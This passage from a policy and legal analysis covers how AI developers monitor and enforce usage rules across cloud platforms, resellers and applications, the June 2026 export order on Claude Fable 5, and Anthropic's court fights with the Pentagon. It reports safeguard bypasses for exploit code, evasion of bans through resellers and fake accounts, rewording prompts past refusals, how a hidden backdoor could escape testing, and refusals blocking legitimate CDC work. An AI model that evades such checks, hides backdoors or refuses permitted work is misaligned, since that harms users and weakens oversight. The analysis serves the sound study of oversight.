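| Amazon Bedrock | The model's `allowed_modes` and the mode in force | If Fable's list includes `none`, the account has approval for zero data retention |
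| Google | The type of agreement, and whether the project has accepted the Advanced AI Safety Addendum | A master agreement exempts the customer from logging on most Google models, but not from the addendum |
| Google | Any zero-retention approval from the developer | Approval exempts the project from the addendum |
| Microsoft, for models it sells itself | `ContentLogging` in the Azure resource's settings | "False" means Microsoft stores nothing for human abuse review; if the entry is missing, storage is on |
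| Microsoft, for Claude | The hosting option and the Azure subscription's retention setting | Anthropic runs the model under either hosting option |

On Bedrock, a customer can have different settings in different regions and projects, so a single screenshot may not show the setting that applies to the application. A project's setting takes priority over the account's. The setting also shows only what the customer permits. An account set to `aws_review` still has no retained traffic from Opus 4.8, because that model doesn't require retention. The assessor should run the check for the model, project and region that the application uses.

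An organisation can also block its staff from turning retention on. If it does, Fable is unavailable unless Anthropic has approved the account for zero data retention. An assessor can therefore test a customer's claim that its staff can't use a Covered Model by calling the model and seeing whether the request fails.

Four contract clauses matter most. The first should bind the customer to the developer's usage policy, and the second should require the customer to answer questions about its use of the model. Both are in section D.2 of Anthropic's terms for Bedrock. The third, in section I.3, gives the power to suspend. The fourth should allow the cloud company to tell the developer about a violation. Without it, the cloud company may have no clear right to share its evidence with the developer. If people use the model through an application, the application builder's own contracts also need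 checking.

The assessor should find out who reads email sent to the address on the cloud account. AWS sends its questions about suspected abuse there, and at many companies that address belongs to whoever opened the account years ago.

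## Applications and resellers between the developer and the user

A developer or cloud company usually knows which business pays for an account, but that business may serve thousands of people. A homework app, for example, can answer all its pupils' questions through one account with Anthropic. The pupils have accounts with the app, and Anthropic may know nothing about them.

### Five thousand users on one account

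Suppose the app has 5,000 users, each of whom sends 20 requests a day. If the developer's classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent requests, the app's account produces about 100 false alarms a day, and that number will often vary by 10 in either direction by chance. If one user then asks for help with malware five times and the classifier flags all five requests, the day's total rises to about 105, which is within the normal variation.

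The same five flags would stand out if the developer could sort them by user. A person who sends 20 innocent requests a day triggers 0.02 false alarms on average. If false alarms are independent, the chance that this person triggers five or more in one day is about 1 in 65 billion. The real chance is much higher because one innocent project can set off the classifier repeatedly, but a reviewer would still have good reason to read the five requests.

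The classifier can block all five without knowing who sent them, but penalizing the sender is harder. If the developer closes the account, 4,999 other people lose the app. If it leaves the account open, the violator can keep trying. This dilemma gets worse as an application grows, so a violator is probably safest in a large, respectable application whose account the developer would be reluctant to close.

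### A code for each user

The application can attach to each request a code that stands for the user who sent it. It might make the code by hashing the user's account number with a secret key, so that the same user always gets the same code. The developer can then see that one user sent five flagged requests without learning the user's name. The developer reports the code to the application, which looks up the user and closes that one account instead of all 5,000.

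A code that identifies each user works only if the application can tell its users apart. A shop's website may let anyone use its chatbot without logging in, so a returning visitor looks like a new one. Each code is also tied to an account on a single application, so the developer can't use it to connect a person's activity on two different applications.

The developer also has to trust the application to send truthful codes. An honest company has a strong incentive to do so, because the codes protect it from losing its whole account over one user, but a reseller hiding its customers lacks that incentive.

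### Passing the rules down a chain of contracts

AWS's published terms for Claude require a customer "and its Users" to follow Anthropic's usage policy when using the model. The customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, must help Anthropic verify the customer's identity, and may not resell access without Anthropic's approval. If any user breaks the policy, Anthropic may suspend the customer's access to the whole service without owing the customer anything for the disruption. OpenAI's agreement, by contrast, lets OpenAI first ask the customer to suspend the individual user.

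The homework app's users have agreed only to the app's own terms, not to its contract with Anthropic, so the app must copy Anthropic's rules into those terms and reserve the right to close accounts. Otherwise the contract could require the app to enforce rules that it has no right to enforce against its users. If the app sells to schools, the schools need similar terms with their pupils. If each of three companies in a chain has a 90% chance of passing a rule on properly, the rule reaches the user in only about 73% of cases.

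Sometimes the developer's usage policy doesn't reach the user at all. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes how the Chinese developer Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One user, probably connected to the Chinese military, submitted data about one person from surveillance cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The user had no way of knowing that Claude was involved or that Anthropic's rules on surveillance applied.

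### Monitoring by the application

An application often has better evidence of compliance than the developer does. For example, the claims handler's application can record that the handler opened the file, spent 20 minutes on it and rewrote the letter before sending it. That doesn't prove the handler thought carefully, but it is much better evidence of human review than anything in Claude's traffic. An assessor of the insurance rule should therefore ask for the application's logs before the developer's.

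The company that runs the application can also respond in proportion to the violation, by warning one user, limiting that user's requests or telephoning the user's employer. But it usually earns money from each user, so it loses revenue when it closes accounts. The developer's threat to suspend the whole application gives the company a reason to act anyway.

That threat has little effect when the intermediary's business depends on the violation. The operator of the platform behind the blocked chikungunya application treated Claude's refusals as a nuisance to its customers, who included virologists. Anthropic says that after it banned the linked accounts, the platform's users still reached Claude through companies with zero data retention. Those companies may not have known about this, and Anthropic had no stored text from them to examine.

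OpenAI now requires prior approval for platforms that give third parties direct access to its models. This lets OpenAI ask how a platform will monitor its users before it has any, but only if the platform applies for approval.

### Rules about location and ownership

Some rules restrict who may use a model, regardless of what they ask it. Anthropic's regional policy covers the user's location and the ownership of the user's company. OpenAI's rule on China is mainly about location. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) states that the company does not allow access to its models from China. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, however.

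*數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese report from 台灣產經新聞網, relates that OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they sell AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The US Defense Department has listed all three parent companies as linked to the Chinese military. The sales were legal and consistent with OpenAI's rule, but Anthropic's rule would forbid them.

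Anthropic's rule covers more companies but is harder to enforce, because network addresses don't show who a company's shareholders are. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* cites a newspaper's finding that some Chinese companies used Claude through foreign subsidiaries and cloud platforms, including Microsoft's. This broke Anthropic's terms but reportedly no US or Chinese law. Anthropic has started looking for indirect signs, such as the time zone on a user's computer. The time zone alone is weak evidence, because Beijing, Singapore, Manila and Perth all have the same time.

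### False accounts and resellers in 2026

In February, Anthropic reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges in the distillation campaigns it had found. In June it told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 false accounts for 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks, according to 台灣產經新聞網. Anthropic published higher figures in September:

| Company Anthropic named | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | False accounts |
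|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 on the busiest day |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure published |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

These campaigns add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. The two totals cover different periods, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting campaigns, so the true growth could be smaller.

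Per-account averages help explain why the accounts were hard to find. Moonshot's 300,000 forwarded requests, spread over 5,380 accounts and ten days, averaged fewer than six per account per day, which is less than many office workers use Claude. On Alibaba's busiest day, each account averaged more than 800 exchanges.

Some resellers also collect what their customers write. Anthropic found that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, had trained on conversations bought from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. Because the reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Anthropic concluded that its purpose was to gather training data.

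OpenAI has also described networks of "unauthorized resellers of OpenAI's services", in a February memo to Congress quoted by Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an operation, under way by early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. By November the company was closing thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on an OpenAI announcement. OpenAI closes whole networks of linked accounts at once because banning them one at a time leaves the rest working.

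Closing linked accounts together is faster, but it puts more innocent users at risk. On November 8, people on social media complained of sudden OpenAI account closures. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) reports that many had shared or resold accounts, though some said they had used only their own. OpenAI had not commented, so the scale and cause are uncertain. In an earlier case, OpenAI apologised to a security researcher after taking 11 days to restore their account.

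Bans have not ended the resale of model access. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a US House committee found that Chinese users kept their access through resellers and other intermediaries after American developers tightened controls. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) argues that the US government already has the tools to pursue the resellers. Prosecution can lead to penalties that a developer can't impose, though probably not for a reseller in a country that won't cooperate.

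### Identity checks on customers

A developer can also ask customers to prove who they are. Anthropic can require identity verification when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. In February it had already strengthened checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the routes people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts.

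Some researchers want cloud companies to check the identity of anyone training a large model, as banks have long had to do with their customers. Ansari points out that this is much easier for training than for everyday use. A company that trains a large model is an identifiable customer with a long-running job, while an API receives enormous numbers of small requests, many of them written by software.

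Identity checks also cover only the customer. Anthropic could inspect the homework app's registration papers and its director's passport without learning anything about the 5,000 users. A shell company like MiniMax's may have genuine papers, so the check would need to establish who owns it.

### The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on June 9, 2026. Three days later, it received an export control order from the US Commerce Department. The order required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access, according to law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according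 to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day, although the order did not forbid Americans to use them. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to do so to ensure compliance. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, that the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

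The complete shutdown happened because users could not be identified and there was no time to fix that. The government issued the order itself because it had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same.

The explanation for the shutdown comes from Anthropic itself, but the way people reach its models makes it credible. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's analysis, notes that the restriction could cover API calls, internal company tools and autonomous agents as well as direct logins. Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' employees and of the people using its customers' applications.

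Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, under the definition Commerce used, a foreign national is someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, so checking passports would not have been enough. A French engineer with permanent residence in California could have used Fable, but a French colleague visiting for a week could not, even though their passports, network addresses and employer might all look the same. In the earlier formula, P(seen) was 1 because Anthropic received every request, but P(recognised) was close to 0. Because a mistake carried criminal penalties, turning the models off was the only safe way to comply that evening.

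The government eased the order on June 26 by changing whom it covered. Lutnick exempted organisations on an attached list from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic could apply the revised order because it only had to match customer accounts to a list of names.

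Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also wrongly flags more ordinary coding. In practice, this tighter screening of all users replaced the rule about who could use Fable; Anthropic had not found a way to check nationality. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

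The order's legality is doubtful. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such access. The government could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to handing over the technology, but Harvard Law Review finds this hard to reconcile with the existing rules because a user never sees the weights or source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. The head of the department's export control bureau later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

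A government could try again with firmer legal authority. An assessor should therefore ask whether a customer can list the people and tools that use a particular model. A customer that can't would have the same difficulty as Anthropic, on a smaller scale.

### Fewer blocks for verified professionals

Identifying users can also let a developer give some of them more freedom. Anthropic sets Fable's classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that are probably innocent, because some harmful requests look similar. This mostly hinders people who defend networks for a living. Through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, they can identify themselves and apply for safeguards that block less of their work.

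Knowing who the user is can change whether a developer should answer a request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer refuses any request with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to harm. Among unidentified people who ask for code that exploits a particular weakness, 1 in 200 intends harm, so the developer refuses them all, including the 199 in every 200 who don't. Among verified professionals the figure is 1 in 10,000, so the developer can answer them. If the request also names a hospital's live server, which makes harm 20 times as likely, the chance for a verified professional rises to about 1 in 500, and the developer should refuse.

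A professional can still misuse the model, and a thief can steal a professional's account, so providers pair fewer blocks with more logging. Google Cloud, for example, logs everything that customers in the programme send to Claude and receive from it. Replacing some blocks with logging is reasonable for security testing, where most requests are harmless, but not for uses that could do irreversible damage before a reviewer reads the log.

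Checking a user's credentials also doesn't show whether the work is acceptable. In May 2026, Anthropic found a researcher using two of its weaker models to study how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher was outside the supported regions but worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context, and might well have passed a credential check. The concern was that the project could produce a virus able to spread between people, and someone had to read the plans to see that.

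### Privacy, exclusion and the burden on small firms

Checking individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that checking training runs does not, and Ansari finds that the law on such checks lags behind the technology. A code identifying each user lets a developer collect months of one person's questions. If the developer also holds that person's identity documents, a single theft could expose both.

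An application can help protect users' privacy by keeping their names and giving the developer only a code for each user. Anthropic's practice of requiring identification after signs of abuse also spares most users from having to provide it. Neither measure offers much protection from a court, which can order both companies to hand over what they have.

The second objection is that rules about identity exclude people who have done nothing wrong. *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (Kelley, 2026) reports that more than 30 professionals from industry and universities called for Fable's return in June, citing the need to repair vulnerable networks. Verification can also exclude a self-taught researcher with no employer, who may be as skilled and honest as a bank's security team but have less proof of it. Defenders of these rules reply that other models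 remain available, as Claude Opus 4.8 did throughout the June shutdown. That is a fair answer for most work, but it is less convincing for someone defending a network against attackers who have stronger tools.

Small firms complain instead about the work that compliance requires. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify every direct and indirect connection to the restricted models, work out which foreign nationals could use them, and keep records of when they cut off access. A bank can give that job to its compliance department, but a start-up with three employees might turn away foreign customers, which would make the exclusion worse.

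The usual reply is that duties should depend on risk, and that developers should carry more of them than the firms that build on their models. Ansari cites researchers who want voluntary guidance and duties on developers before any direct regulation of the firms. For a small homework app, it may be enough to give each user a unique code and have an employee answer the developer's emails. A firm whose application writes exploit code should verify its users however small it is, because one of them could do as much damage as a customer of a large company.

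## Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

Anthropic knows who its customer is on the Pentagon's classified networks, but it can't read the requests sent to Claude there. It can read requests made through a homework app, even when it doesn't know who the users are. Its usage policy applies on the classified networks too, but only a contract requires the Pentagon to follow it.

Details of such a deployment would normally stay private, but these became public because Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case on August 27 and set out the undisputed facts. Most of the technical facts come from written declarations by two Anthropic executives, so they are the company's own account. But the government offered no evidence against that account, even though it had a strong motive to challenge it,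 since its original case was based on the assumption that Anthropic had secret access to its deployed models.

### How Claude Gov reaches a military system

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a group of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. A new model goes through four steps:

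1. Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, a company that works for the Pentagon directly.
2. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the model's security. Evaluators also give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.
3. If the Pentagon approves the model, the department or its contractor runs it.
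4. If Anthropic wants to change the model, it has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon must test and approve before using it.

Once a model is running, Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model can't change by itself either, so people keep using the copy that passed the tests until the Pentagon replaces it.

Anthropic's commercial service has three layers of protection. Claude Gov has weaker versions of at least two of them:

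| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to refuse some requests | Anthropic tailors the model to government work |
| Safeguards around the model | They detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene | One limited safeguard records risk scores but can't intervene |
| Usage policy | The published rules | Fewer restrictions, with two firm prohibitions |

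Anthropic can't read the risk scores. Whoever runs the system may be able to, but the ruling does not mention anyone at the Pentagon reviewing them. Even the highest possible score would not change Claude's answer to a prompt, and Anthropic would never learn of it.

### Two rules that Anthropic could not check

Anthropic's policy for military users allowed some uses forbidden to its ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce either prohibition by technical means, which is why Judge Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit".

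Suppose an analyst gives Claude Gov the location records of two million phones and asks which were near a certain building on three evenings. The analyst's office may know whether the phones belong to Americans, but the safeguard's risk score probably can't show it. Anthropic has neither the prompt nor the score, so it would learn of a breach only if someone at the Pentagon, a contractor or a journalist revealed it.

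### What Anthropic could still do

Refusals trained into the model's weights still work on a network that Anthropic can't reach, but they can also block legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government so that the agency could use the model in a way that suited its mission and expertise.

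The refusals took effect without anyone watching, but they stopped a legitimate user. Anthropic could fix the problem for the CDC once it heard about it. On a classified system, a mistaken refusal built into the model lasts until the Pentagon approves a replacement model or the user finds wording that avoids the refusal. A user who wants to break a rule can also keep rewording the request, because Anthropic sees none of the attempts.

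Anthropic could also withhold its next model, but that would not stop a breach already under way, because the current model would keep working. Over time the Pentagon would fall behind customers with newer versions, unless it could buy something comparable elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a cloud-only agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

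The last option was to end the contract, which would take away the customer's right to use Claude, but someone on the customer's side would still have to switch the model off. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. When the relationship broke down, President Trump ordered a phase-out of up to six months and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help. Hegseth had also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies' output for national defence, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

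An ordinary customer can't threaten a supplier in this way. If an insurer kept using Claude after Anthropic had ended its contract, Anthropic could sue with a fairly good chance of winning. A suit against the Pentagon for breach of contract would require evidence Anthropic had no way to collect, much of it probably classified.

### A question about one military operation

The court record contains one example of Anthropic apparently asking how the military had used Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war who negotiated with the company, stated in March 2026 that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The executive had made the comment to a company that sells operational support software to the Pentagon.

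The executive's meaning is disputed. Michael presented the comment as questioning, during active military operations, whether the use was proper, although the existing contract clearly permitted it. Judge Lin found nothing in the Pentagon's records to show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use. Before the government acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

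The ruling doesn't explain how the executive knew of the operation, but the information can't have come from reading the Pentagon's prompts. A developer in this position has to rely on news reports and on conversations with the companies between it and the Pentagon. Those companies have little reason to be open, because the Pentagon is their customer too and some of what they know may be secret.

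Asking questions also turned out to be risky. Michael listed the episode among his reasons for regarding Anthropic as a threat. His reaction is understandable, since a commander who hears during an operation that a supplier is asking questions may wonder whether the supplier is about to withdraw. But a developer that can't see its model in use can monitor it only by asking questions, and that becomes difficult if the customer treats them as hostile.

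In the Israeli case, Microsoft could check the journalists' claims against its own storage and billing records. To check a similar report about Claude Gov, Anthropic would have to ask the Pentagon or a contractor.

### From "any lawful use" to a designation as a supply chain risk

The restrictions had been in place for about two years before a public dispute over them began. During that time, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

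In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave.

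On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept that language. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, before the deadline, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

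On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Later that week, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The two sides were still negotiating on March 4, when Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

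### The government's case against Anthropic

The government's first objection was about who makes military decisions. Congress and the courts already limit what the armed forces may do. In a four-page memo supporting the designation, Michael argued that a supplier who adds its own limits "seeks to grant itself an operational veto". As an example, he later said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two rules.

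Anthropic may have meant the exception as a concession, but a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. This objection applies whether or not Anthropic can switch Claude off. Military lawyers would presumably treat the contract as binding, so its restrictions could stop a lawful operation even though Anthropic had no technical way to stop it.

Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the military depends on a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

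The government's other main objection was that nobody can fully inspect an AI model. An engineer can't read the weights and list everything the model will do. Michael wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways of controlling it). The government later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model to reflect its own moral and policy views.

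Testing reduces this risk but can't remove it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden change affects 1 prompt in 100,000 and that testers try 10,000 prompts. The chance that they see the change at least once is:

1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

Testers would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing the change. If the model answered 5 million prompts a year, the change would affect about 50 of them. Testers can improve their odds by concentrating on the situations that matter most, but someone who planted the change deliberately could hide it behind an unusual phrase that no tester would think of.

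The Pentagon therefore said that it had to be able to trust whoever trained the model, and that it no longer trusted Anthropic. It cited the company's statements to the press, the question about the operation, the CDC's refused prompts and the two restrictions themselves. The government added that buying from another company would not have been enough, because Claude could still reach military systems through a subcontractor. It also asked the courts to defer to its expertise in predicting such risks.

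Together, the two objections create a sharp conflict between a supplier's control and a buyer's independence. Anthropic's most reliable way to enforce its rules on a military network would be to train the next model to refuse more. But to the Pentagon, a model that Anthropic had altered to follow its policies would look much like the one the Pentagon feared.

### The San Francisco judgment for Anthropic

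Judge Lin rejected most of the government's case. Before she ruled, the government had dropped its most alarming claim, which Michael had made on March 17, that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the danger of new versions, and the government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

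Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude and decides when to install it. The government offered no evidence that its tests would miss a harmful change, and did not claim that its audit of the existing Anthropic technology had found any tampering. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. The calculation above would apply equally to any other developer's model, so it can't be why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

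The law at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering secret acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract negotiation, and she saw no basis for inferring from this that it might commit sabotage. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had not explained why less drastic measures would fail, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence.

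She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Anthropic lost only some claims against individual agencies and its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers.

The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it. The Justice Department had said in earlier arguments that the restrictions still allowed contractors to use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note on the law firm Wiley's website.

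The judgment does not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude or accept Anthropic's rules. Lin wrote that the department remained free to choose its own AI supplier. The judgment protected Anthropic from punishment for insisting on the two rules, but it did not give the company any new way to see how the military uses its models or make either rule easier to enforce.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

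### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

Hegseth had also relied on a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under that law. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

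The judges' questions in May focused more on the model's predictability than on remote access. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao's description of it as "a fundamental black box". If unpredictability is the risk, showing that Anthropic can't reach a running model does little to address it.

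On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote for himself and Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The finding applied whether the Pentagon or a contractor had put Claude there.

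The most detailed account of the reasoning is CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, strongly opposes the ruling but quotes the opinion at length. The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 law covers anyone who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that the whole list describes hostile acts. The majority held that "manipulate" can simply mean to control something skilfully, that "deny" can mean to decline to allow it, and that the relevant question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

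Henderson read the same words as targeting "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, under the majority's definition, a contractor would immediately become a risk if it was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

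| | San Francisco, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Key words | An "adversary" may "sabotage" or "subvert" | "Sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Is an open contract restriction enough? | No | It can be, because motive doesn't matter |
| Result | The court rejected the designation and the wider bans | The Pentagon may exclude Claude |

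Both results can stand because the laws differ. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law, while the San Francisco judgment protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and from Hegseth's ban on doing business with military contractors. But the two courts differed sharply on how far to trust the government's account of the danger.

If Henderson's warning about the majority's definition is right, a developer that can block a military customer's forbidden uses is easier to exclude than one that only asks the customer to promise to follow its rules. The majority's reasoning might also cover refusals trained into a model, since refusing is another way of not allowing a use, though the Pentagon would still have to decide that the refusals posed a risk.

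A developer also has to consider how much exclusion would cost. Anthropic estimated that the original measures would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. The estimate is too high for the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld, which was narrower than the original measures. Still, a smaller developer might drop a rule it couldn't check anyway rather than risk exclusion.

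### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also argues that Hegseth denied it the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required.

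The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could rehear the case and still reach the same result. Until the court acts, a developer negotiating with the Pentagon has to assume that openly insisting on a restriction can be enough to get its model excluded.

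## OpenAI's cloud-only agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on February 27, 2026, hours after the break with Anthropic. The next day, OpenAI argued that its limits would be easier to enforce than Anthropic's because they depended on how it deployed its models as well as on a contract. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude Gov, but OpenAI said it would run the safeguards around its models itself and could therefore "independently verify" that nobody crossed its limits.

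If OpenAI is right, a developer can enforce a rule on a classified network without relying on the customer's assurances. Whether it is right depends on several technical claims and on a contractual permission that OpenAI has not published.

### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI has three limits, which it calls red lines. It forbids the Pentagon to use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. According to OpenAI, other developers have relied mainly on usage policies to protect such limits, while its own agreement adds safeguards that work together:

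1. The models run only in the cloud, meaning in data centres, and never on edge devices such as drones.
2. OpenAI runs the safety stack and updates its classifiers.
3. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the Pentagon, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".
4. OpenAI can therefore check for itself that the Pentagon respects the limits.
5. The Pentagon can't build fully autonomous weapons with the models, because that would require edge deployment.

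Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also assured his staff that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply.

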